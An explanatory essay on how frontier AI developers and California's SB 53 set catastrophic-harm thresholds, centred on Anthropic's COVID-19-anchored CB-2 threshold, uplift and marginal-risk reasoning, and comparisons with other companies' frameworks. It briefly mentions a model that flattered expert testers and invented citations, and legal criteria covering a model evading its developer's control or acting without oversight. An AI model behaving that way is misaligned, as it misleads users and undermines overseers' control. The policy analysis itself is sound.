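# Past disasters as severity thresholds for AI risk, and whether one model's contribution to a larger one can be estimated

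## What it means to set a threshold by a past disaster

A severity threshold is the size of harm above which a risk counts as catastrophic. Some AI developers and lawmakers set it as a number of deaths or dollars. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, uses a past disaster in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under it, an AI system needs stronger safeguards once it could stand in for the scarce experts who design new chemical or biological weapons, if those weapons could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". A named disaster used to express or justify a threshold is called a historical anchor.

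To apply Anthropic's sentence to a particular model, a developer would have to know how bad COVID-19 was, and by which measure. The developer would also have to know whether anyone will try to build such a weapon, whether they would succeed with the model's help, how they would have fared without it, and how far the damage would spread if they succeeded.

Only the first of these questions is about the past, and even that one has no single answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of a series on the dangers its models pose, collects several estimates. In mid-2020 the United Nations expected the world to lose nearly $8.5 trillion of output over 2020 and 2021. The International Monetary Fund later projected $28 trillion over 2020–25. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the harm to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, including a money value for lost health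 and life. Estimates of excess deaths worldwide run from 7 to 13 million. Some of the spread comes from different periods and definitions of loss, but the anchor's wording doesn't specify which to use. A developer who wanted to turn "COVID-19" into a dollar figure could defend two numbers that differ by more than a factor of three.

### Severity is half of a risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international guide for safety standards in defining risk as the probability of harm to people combined with the severity of that harm. A severity threshold fixes the severity but leaves the probability unspecified.

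Older industries usually set limits on both likelihood and severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this combination a risk threshold and gives examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Anthropic's COVID-19 anchor sets a level of severity but no numerical limit on likelihood. The company instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause harm of this kind, so the limit on likelihood depends on how "significantly" is interpreted.

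AI companies mostly act on a different kind of threshold, a capability threshold, which is a stated level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic, announcing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the principle as an if-then commitment. If a model passes a certain level of ability, for example in biology that could assist weapons work, then stricter protections against misuse and theft follow. Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model's abilities before releasing it, whereas the severity of a disaster is known only after it happens.

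Koessler and colleagues think companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then map the ways a model could lead to harm, work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and set the capability threshold there. The researchers recommend relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. That seems sensible, but someone still has to work out which level of ability corresponds to which level of risk, and testing the model alone isn't enough to do that.

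Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, combines a capability (replacing scarce experts) with a severity (consequences on the scale of COVID-19).

### Uplift, baseline, marginal risk and absolute risk

Four more terms are easier to explain with an example that doesn't involve AI. Suppose a town's bicycle thieves try to break 100 locks a year with hand tools and succeed with 20. A hardware shop then starts selling a cordless cutter, and with it the thieves break 60 locks in 100. This improvement is called uplift, which is the gain in a person's performance on a task when a tool or a model helps.

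The baseline is the number of thefts the town would have each year without this shop's cutter. If nobody else sells one, the baseline is 20 and the shop's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, is 40. If the shop across the road already sells the same cutter, the thieves would have bought theirs there. The baseline is then 60 and the marginal risk is about zero, even though the cutter is just as good. Absolute risk is the total from all sources, which is 60 thefts a year in both cases.

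If five shops sell the cutter, each can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though the town now loses 60 bicycles a year instead of 20.

This is roughly why Anthropic reports on both absolute and marginal risk. It defines "absolute risk" as the risk that would exist industry-wide if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the town, that would be the thefts if every shop sold this cutter with the same checks at the till. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive's signature on the risk report isn't enough, and the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

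The estimate of a model's contribution can change greatly with the baseline, and Anthropic uses more than one. To assess marginal risk in the February *Risk Report*, it compares against a world that contains other developers' systems. For the CB-2 threshold, it gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model released in late 2026 might add a great deal compared with the 2023 baseline and almost nothing compared with its current rivals. People disagree about which comparison is fair, and part of that disagreement is about causation in general.

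### The quantity at issue

With these terms the developer's problem fits on one line. Let L be the loss from the worst single event in a year, in deaths or in dollars, and let s be the severity threshold. The chance that L is larger than s is an exceedance probability. The model's contribution is the difference between two of them:

Δ(s) = P(L > s, with the model) − P(L > s, without the model)

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk threshold with this form: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Here X is s, and Y is the largest Δ the company will accept.

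The difference could in principle be negative, if a model helped the people who detect and treat disease more than it helped attackers. Anthropic finds it hard to envision AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing the AI-assisted risks from new chemical and biological weapons.

Each of the two probabilities depends on three unknowns:

- λ, how often per year somebody attempts the harm, or an accident or a malfunctioning system sets it off
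- p, the chance that an attempt succeeds
- q(s), the chance that a successful attempt grows into a loss larger than s

If attempts occur independently at a steady average rate, the exceedance probability is 1 − exp(−λ × p × q(s)). For rare events, this is very nearly λ × p × q(s).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one attempt every two years, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and one success in 100 grows past the threshold. The yearly probability of passing the threshold is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 20,000. A model that doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, and changes nothing else, adds another one in 20,000. If one success in ten grew past the threshold instead, the same doubling would add one in 2,000.

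In general, if a model multiplies p by some factor k and leaves the rest alone, then

Δ(s) ≈ (k − 1) × λ × p × q(s)

where λ, p and q(s) take their baseline values. An experiment on uplift can tell a developer something about k. It can't tell the developer what k multiplies, which is the risk that existed already. Two worlds in which the baseline risk differs by a factor of ten would produce identical results in the laboratory and a tenfold difference in Δ.

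A model may change more than p. It might raise λ by encouraging people who would otherwise never have tried, or raise q(s) by helping to design a pathogen that spreads further than a natural one. The second possibility is a large part of why Anthropic worries about novel weapons separately from known ones.

Anthropic's published reasoning follows a similar chain, mostly without numbers. The company wrote in February that a novel weapon would cause a catastrophe only if a well-resourced group attempted to design one in violation of international agreements, succeeded in developing it, and then released it, deliberately or not. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It also concedes that this threat is "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations".

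Anthropic's August 2026 report used a more formal approach for misalignment, the danger that an AI system itself acts against its developers' intentions. Its factors are the probability that the problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm which safeguards fail to stop. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called this an accounting identity, fine "if you could measure these things". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Anthropic's ratings for the factors, which are words such as "low", "very low" and "somewhat low". One factor has no rating. These ratings can't be multiplied to estimate a probability that could be compared with a limit, though the identity is still useful because it shows readers which claims they could dispute.

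The same objection applies to Δ(s). Writing it down shows how much a developer is assuming when all the evidence concerns one factor, but it doesn't make Δ(s) measurable.

### Why "larger than COVID-19" is a hard place to measure

Using a famous disaster as the threshold makes q(s) harder to estimate, more so than the other two unknowns. People choose such disasters because they were extreme, so s lies at or beyond the edge of the record, where there are few or no events to count.

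The number of past events as severe as COVID-19 depends on which record one consults. Anthropic notes that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and their casualties limited. None of them was nearly as deadly as COVID-19. A handful of epidemics have been comparable or worse. The sources Anthropic cites include estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 2% of the world's population and the Black Death 30% of Europe's. But those were natural outbreaks in populations with very different medicine, so using them as evidence about an engineered weapon requires an argument.

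A developer must extrapolate from smaller events to larger ones, and the result depends on how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. Some kinds of loss have fat tails, meaning that very large events are common enough to dominate the total, so the number of ordinary events is a poor guide to the damage from the worst one. Raising the threshold from "as bad as COVID-19" to "far worse" makes a model less likely to cross it, but also makes it harder to find out whether the model has.

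### Three uses of a historical anchor

Anchors can still be useful, depending on what people use them for, and the same phrase can serve quite different purposes in one document.

A developer can use an anchor to set the scope, meaning which harms its staff study at all. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as a separate step from setting the criteria for acceptable risk. It requires much less evidence, because the developer only has to show that a type of event could plausibly reach the anchor's size. In February, for example, Anthropic prioritized biological threats with pandemic potential over chemical ones, reasoning that a chemical campaign would probably need many smaller attacks to become catastrophic, which would give the authorities chances to notice. That decision would stand even if an estimate of pandemic losses were wrong by a factor of three. Anthropic also argues that even a modest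 but nontrivial increase in the risk of harms this large deserves high priority, which one can accept without knowing Δ(s).

A past disaster can also convey scale. Most readers can't picture ten million deaths or $16 trillion in losses, but they remember the COVID-19 pandemic. For this purpose, a decent account of the harm it did is enough, and disagreements among economists matter little. The main danger is that readers will mistake the comparison for a forecast.

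It is more demanding to use such a threshold as a test that a model can pass or fail. Anthropic applied the CB-2 threshold this way to successive models in 2026. It judged that Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the next version, Mythos 5.1, did not cross the threshold. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that the model likely did not meet the threshold, and added that evaluation at this depth is likely to be too shallow for more powerful models.

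For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged whether the model could functionally replace rare experts. That is a question about ability, and testers can at least make progress on it. Whether such a replacement would make an event on the scale of COVID-19 appreciably more likely is a question about Δ(s). To answer it with a pass or a fail, a developer must know both probabilities in the formula precisely enough to tell whether their difference exceeds the threshold, at a value of s for which there are almost no recorded events. Using a past disaster to set the scope requires only that the harm be possible, and using one to convey scale requires only that the event happened.

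Even the part about ability is hard to settle because, as Anthropic says in its discussion of known weapons, nobody is sure how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory knowledge matters, and testers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

Errors also matter more once a verdict has consequences. If a dangerous model passes, it is released with weaker protection than it needs. If a harmless one fails, the restrictions hurt legitimate users, and Anthropic warns that blocking every use relevant to novel weapons could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. Mowshowitz expects companies to use judgment, revising or working around the threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and treating an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed even when it hasn't.

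## Policy evidence: Anthropic's COVID-19 threshold and its revision

Anthropic has worded its upper threshold for weapons work in three ways since March 2025, and only the last two mention COVID-19. In the third version, the company lowered the amount of harm a weapon has to threaten, which makes the threshold easier to cross, but it also changed the kind of help a model has to give, which makes it harder. Whether the present CB-2 threshold is easier or harder to cross than the previous one depends on which change matters more in practice.

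### Three wordings

The earliest version mentioned no disaster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set a threshold called CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it by substantially helping "moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams. That could include designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing work, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic didn't specify how much harm the weapons would have to do. It expected a model that crossed the threshold to require AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) safeguards, one step above the strictest set it had then defined, and planned to write the details later.

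Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, added the comparison to COVID-19. The threshold now covered any "threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, rather than states in particular. A model met it if it could "significantly help" them make and use weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of "past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold because, as Anthropic explained in the February *Risk Report*, access to materials is a bigger obstacle to them than lack of knowledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April 2, kept the same threshold.

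Anthropic replaced this threshold on May 26, in version 3.3 of its policy. It made five more changes to the policy in July, none of them to the threshold. The right-hand column below follows the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026), as it stands in 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | "Threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team" |
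| What the model must be able to do | "Significantly help" them create or obtain the weapons and deploy them | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier, so that the team can manage without a world-leading specialist |
| How severe the harm could be | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
| Where COVID-19 appears | In the threshold itself | In a footnote explaining "catastrophic harm" |

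Much of the detail in the current version is in its other footnotes. The "small number" of specialists who could do the work might number in the hundreds. The team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs, which is modest for a weapons project. Anthropic explains that it wanted to describe a team a real attacker could assemble. Because of the 2023 baseline, set in another footnote, a model can still meet the threshold even if a rival's model had already made the specialist unnecessary.

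Anthropic also changed what it would do if a model crossed the threshold. It now plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats early. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Crossing the threshold today would therefore probably commit Anthropic to less than it had expected in 2025.

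### How large COVID-19 was

The newer threshold is lower on severity. Any weapon that could do damage far beyond COVID-19's could also do comparable damage, and many weapons may meet only the newer threshold. The new wording is also less vague. Anthropic never said how much worse "far beyond" meant, so one reader could take it to mean three times COVID-19's damage and another thirty times. The current threshold is roughly equal to COVID-19's damage, so readers can disagree only about how large that damage was.

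The global estimates in the February *Risk Report* range from $8.5 trillion to $28 trillion, partly because they cover different years. But estimates for the same years also differ. The International Monetary Fund's figure for 2020 and 2021 was $11 trillion, about 30% more than the United Nations expected for those two years. The Fund's $28 trillion projection for 2020–25 dates from October 2020. By 2022, according to a paper by the economists Glennerster, Snyder and Tan that Anthropic quotes, the Fund expected a loss of $13.8 trillion by 2024, about half as much over a period one year shorter. The same paper lists a further $10–17 trillion in future productivity and earnings lost to school disruption. Adding this to the $13.8 trillion gives $24–31 trillion, a range that includes the Fund's earlier $28 trillion projection but counts different losses.

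The Institute for Progress's estimate of $16 trillion for the United States also has a wide range, from $10 trillion to $22 trillion. The institute updated an earlier estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers and reached the same total, but with less economic damage and more harm to mental health. Because the two estimates differ in their components, their agreement on the total is less reassuring than it looks.

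The death toll is no easier to estimate. The range of 7 to 13 million excess deaths comes from *The Economist*, through a citation dated 2022, so it can't include later deaths. In May 2022 the World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, which is above the top of that range.

Anthropic's footnote refers to "consequences", which could mean deaths, economic loss or both. Much of the economic loss from COVID-19 came from restrictions on ordinary activity, so it depended on how governments and the public responded as well as on the virus. An outbreak that killed a tenth as many people but shut schools and ports for a year might cause as much economic loss. A developer can't determine by testing a model which kind of harm a weapon designed with the model's help would do.

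The spread in these estimates matters little for deciding which dangers deserve attention. Mowshowitz cites a calculation from Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, in which a 1% annual chance of another disaster on COVID-19's scale might mean expected damage of "upwards of hundreds of billions of dollars." The expected damage would be $85 billion a year if such a disaster cost $8.5 trillion, and $280 billion if it cost $28 trillion. Anthropic's phrase fits only the higher estimates, but even $85 billion a year would justify a lot of precaution.

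These figures work less well as a dividing line, and Anthropic's own documents don't all use the same one. By Mowshowitz's account, the August report anticipated potential damage at least ten times that of COVID-19, and counted an attempt to build a novel weapon as successful only if the result was much worse than COVID-19. That is close to the severity level of the old threshold, which Anthropic had lowered three months earlier. The report doesn't directly contradict the present threshold, since "comparable to or worse than" includes "much worse than". But an estimate of the risk from weapons much worse than COVID-19 leaves out part of what the present threshold covers, so the chance of exceeding that threshold could be a good deal higher than the estimate.

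### Clarification or revision

Anthropic has described the May change in two ways. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days after version 3.3 took effect, the company published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's testing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' terms, Anthropic presented the change in that system card as a clarification.

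The term "clarification" has some merit. When Anthropic described the danger in February, it already compared the AI's role to that of "a team of world-class human experts" helping with ideas and design. The threshold itself was much looser. Almost any competent scientific assistant "significantly helps" a team of scientists in some sense, and testers could debate at length where significance begins. Whether a particular team could now do without a particular kind of specialist is still a hard question, but it is easier to imagine what an answer would look like.

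Mowshowitz considers models substituting for scarce experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that one. Another critic, writing about the Opus 4.8 system card, said the revision raises the threshold, and pointed out that a model's failure to reach the new threshold doesn't show whether it had reached the old one.

A model that lets an expert team work five times faster has surely given significant help, but if the team already has its world-leading specialist, the model hasn't substituted for anybody. In 2025 Anthropic explicitly counted "substantially accelerating existing processes". Experts who tried to misuse Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's behalf early in 2026 generally agreed that it was a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research. Under the current wording, that sort of help counts only if it lets a team do without an expert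 it would otherwise have had to recruit.

The critics seem to be right that the change to the ability requirement is a revision and that it makes the threshold harder to cross. The lower severity bar could offset this in principle, but it has little effect in practice because models are judged on ability first and Anthropic's testers don't measure severity.

The timing is also awkward, because the new wording came two days before a system card that relied on it. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may relax its rules when it has good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending. The timing doesn't show that Opus 4.8 would have crossed the old threshold, or that Anthropic changed the wording to let the model through. But because the wording changed, readers can't treat the 2026 verdicts as measurements against one fixed threshold.

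### How Anthropic reached its verdicts

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6 and set out the evidence on novel weapons in some detail. Claude models outscored people on every test for which Anthropic had a human score. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, against 0.14 for people with PhDs, and 0.615 on hard puzzles in biological data analysis, against 0.573 for humans. For more routine data work, Anthropic used a result from the previous model, Opus 4.5, which scored 0.732 against 0.623 for human experts. Opus 4.6 also passed the lower mark on all six short tasks in computational biology and the upper mark on three.

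Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. The best support for this came from exercises in which experts worked with the model. One trial measured how much it helped PhD-level scientists with a difficult virology plan. Their work still contained 5.6 critical failures on average, when 1.8 would have been enough for Anthropic to rule out the capability. In another exercise, some results worried some of the experts, but none worried all of them. The experts who praised the model's speed also found that it flattered them, invented citations and had trouble telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. It could not consistently produce biological insights that went beyond the published literature.

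These test scores, counts of mistakes and expert opinions are evidence about scientific skill. None of them estimates how far a weapon would spread or how many people it would kill. Anthropic conceded that this threat is hard to connect to capability evaluations. It also wrote that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help were most likely to matter, and it called its tests "general indications of potential risk".

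The company still ended the chapter by saying that its models lacked the ability to help make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The evidence doesn't address the comparison with COVID-19. The conclusion can stand anyway, because the threshold requires both the ability to help and weapons that damaging, so a model without the ability can't meet it. Once a model does have the ability, someone will have to decide whether the weapons could do that much damage, and these tests won't help with that decision.

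The scores may also understate how capable the model could become if someone stole it. Anthropic had removed some dangerous material from the model's training data, which limited its capabilities. It thought a sophisticated attacker who obtained the model itself, and not just access through a website, could plausibly undo much of this effect with further training.

The next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was harder to judge. It did so well that many of the concrete tests could no longer distinguish it from a still stronger model, and Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgment calls, as hugobowne explains in *Section 2* of an online summary of the system card. Anthropic evaluated the model under the old "significantly help" wording, which hugobowne reproduces in *CB Threat Models*.

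When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 in May, it relied partly on a comparison with Mythos Preview. It published no new risk report, on the grounds that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond the older model. Anthropic discounted the two chemical and biological tests on which Opus 4.8 had done better. That may well have been correct, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in a dangerous capability. The two models also faced different thresholds, because Anthropic had just rewritten the one it applied to Opus 4.8.

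The change of wording matters most for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the model to be below the new threshold but conceded that, without safeguards, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In April the company asked whether a model could significantly help teams with moderate resources and expert backing. The new footnote about millions of dollars and recent PhDs makes it plausible that the two descriptions refer to roughly similar teams. If they do, Mythos 5 seems to have met the ability half of the old threshold. The severity half would have remained open. Anthropic could reasonably have argued that nobody had shown a potential for damage far beyond COVID-19, but it would have had to do so in public, without a test to support the claim.

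The 2025 policy would also have been stricter about uncertainty. It required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. In version 3.0, the company moved away from ruling capabilities in or out and toward an overall assessment of risk, which leaves more room for a verdict as uncertain as the one on Mythos 5.

Despite the verdict, Anthropic launched Fable 5, its generally available model at the time, with "almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It worried that frontier models could accelerate the active offensive weapons programs that several governments probably have. Mowshowitz predicted this behavior. It is good for safety in the short run, but it also means that the threshold isn't working as an if-then commitment.

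This kind of caution relies more heavily on safeguards, which can fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on August 14 and covering the period up to July 15, disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations for about eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company stopped short of saying that its models could replace scarce experts on novel weapons, and rated the risk low with substantial uncertainty. It had used the same words in February, before it built Mythos 5 or the unreleased, somewhat stronger system that the report calls Model 2.

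Mowshowitz thought the evidence about Mythos 5 looked like a good deal of uplift, and accused Anthropic of moving the goalposts by stressing the model's weak ideas and poor strategic judgment. He argued that a team might be missing only one or two specific things, which a single exchange with a model could supply. The wording of the threshold supports his objection, because "end-to-end" describes what the team can accomplish with the model's help and doesn't require the model to carry out every stage. If a team can already do everything except one step that would take a world-leading specialist, a model that supplies that step has arguably substituted for the specialist. The model's poor strategic judgment would then matter little unless strategy was what the team lacked.

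The outside reviewers who agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross the threshold also had doubts about how the company reached that conclusion. Anthropic based most of its case on experts' views of the model's ideas and judgment. It may have consulted fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, the conclusion could depend heavily on which experts Anthropic asked.

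The reviewers also suspected that one of the automated tests, a task involving RNA sequences, understated what the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computing tools and a limit of one million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which would cost about $50. The reviewers put a suitable scientist's wage at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Because models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, the reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changed with it. They were also concerned that the company appeared to have added no new automated tests for CB-2 since the Opus 4.8 card in May.

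The reviewers' sharpest criticism was about independent assessment. Anthropic had let outside groups examine a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 for some dangers, such as a model acting autonomously. It disclosed no such arrangement for chemical and biological weapons, where its evidence was more subjective and its confidence had fallen. The reviewers, who had only what Anthropic had published, wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision and to be able to ask follow-up questions.

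## Policy evidence: death and dollar lines in other company policies and in law

Most other developers and lawmakers set severity thresholds using a number of deaths or dollars, or an adjective such as "severe", rather than a past disaster. Using a number avoids disputes about how bad COVID-19 was. But the thresholds now in use, including COVID-19, differ by a factor of more than 100,000 in deaths. Developers and lawmakers rarely explain the thresholds they chose, and almost none of them specify how likely the harm is allowed to be.

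### OpenAI's two lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, uses the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. According to a footnote, the company chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That reason supports a high bar, but it doesn't explain why the bar is thousands of people rather than hundreds or tens of thousands. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this policy as the foundation of its approach.

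The threshold helps OpenAI decide which dangers to track. Besides being severe, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger is "net new" if the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with tools from before frontier AI. OpenAI suggests 2021 tools as the baseline, two years earlier than the baseline Anthropic uses for CB-2.

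For each danger, OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by enabling people with basic technical training to make known biological weapons. It reaches "Critical" if there is a real risk that it opens up a new kind of route to severe harm with "no ready precedent". One example is a model that lets an expert develop a new biological agent as dangerous as those the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts in its top class, such as smallpox. OpenAI thinks the spread of that ability could cause millions of deaths.

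OpenAI's High and Critical levels need different evidence. OpenAI describes the High risk in biology as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known agents. Past attacks are few, but they give some idea of how often people try. The Critical level by definition has no such record. Anthropic describes its worst biological threat by comparison with a famous disaster, while OpenAI describes a similar one by the lack of a precedent. The two descriptions are compatible because an engineered pathogen could do as much damage as COVID-19 even though no one is known to have deliberately started a pandemic with one.

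OpenAI has a second, much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its older policy may define catastrophic risk differently. The older policy's "thousands" of people is at least 40 times 50, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times $1 billion.

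But the capability descriptions barely changed. For biological and chemical weapons, the newer document's middle tier repeats the High threshold almost word for word, and its top tier repeats the Critical one. OpenAI is therefore using the same capability thresholds to guard against both an attack that kills 51 people and one that kills thousands.

This is defensible, because somebody who can make a known biological weapon might kill 50 people with it or 5,000, and a developer can't tell which by testing the model. But Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to derive capability thresholds from a limit on risk, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have done that. If it had, cutting the death figure by a factor of at least 40 should have changed at least one capability threshold.

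### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs the models that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Google doesn't set a number of deaths or dollars for either level. In statistics, "expected harm" means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, but Google doesn't give a figure for the probability either.

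Google also uses past events to assess the likelihood of harm as well as its size, whereas the COVID-19 anchor concerns only size. When judging whether safeguards are good enough, Google's staff may consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events", such as data on how often people try to misuse similarly capable models. If attempts are frequent, the safeguards need to be stronger.

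Google uses different baselines to define the critical level and to decide on a release. It defines the critical level by comparison with a world without generative AI. When it decides on a release, it may also consider whether rivals already offer similarly capable models with weaker protection, in which case it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. In the town with the bicycle thieves, the cordless cutter would count as dangerous under the first baseline but might still go on sale because another shop already stocks it.

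xAI, which makes the Grok models, has changed its wording more than once. In 2025 it had a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. By the end of that year xAI (2025) had brought California's legal definition of catastrophic risk into its framework. In the version that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) bases its decision to accept a risk on "the scale and probability of harm", without figures for either. That sentence and the one after it match OpenAI's governance framework from a month earlier word for word, so they probably reveal little about how xAI in particular weighs a risk.

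Meta has described catastrophic outcomes in words rather than numbers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 company policies by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes three of these outcomes for chemical and biological weapons. They range from the spread of "known medium-impact" weapons among people of low or moderate skill to the development of high-impact weapons with new capabilities. Meta also lists widespread economic damage from fraud. Meta committed to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a route to one of these outcomes if Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on what is already possible without the model. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither does so uniquely, and a strict reader could conclude that neither company has to stop.

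### California's 50 people or $1 billion

The line in OpenAI's governance framework comes from a California law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025).

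The full definition appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators from September 2025. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

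- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would meet the definition. A thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each wouldn't count, despite costing $2 billion in total, because no single incident passes the dollar threshold. If human hackers directed every step of a cyberattack while a model wrote the code, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition however much damage it did. An earlier draft had included models that "assist in a cyberattack".

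Legislators also excluded falls in share value and harm from lawful activity by the federal government. When a model is combined with other software, the resulting harm counts only if the model materially contributed to it. Deciding what is material is a general problem about causation.

The remaining exclusion covers information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are the broad class of general-purpose AI models that includes frontier models. This is a fairly strict baseline, because a developer can argue that a textbook contains the same instructions, but not that a rival's chatbot provides them.

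SB 53 requires companies to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, using capability thresholds that they choose themselves, but it doesn't forbid them to release a model that poses such a risk. They also have to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The severity threshold therefore mostly determines what companies must write about.

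Officials could apply the numbers after a disaster by counting the casualties, though they might still argue about the model's role. Before a disaster, somebody has to decide whether the risk is "foreseeable and material". That phrase serves as a limit on probability, much as "significantly" does in Anthropic's recommendation.

### Where the numbers came from

The committee's 29-page analysis gives no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion, though it does explain the list of things the model must do. An expert group convened by Newsom had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, measured against the dangers society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that each listed capability used to require expert knowledge. That is a sensible argument about which kinds of help matter, but it would apply equally to a threshold of ten deaths or 10,000.

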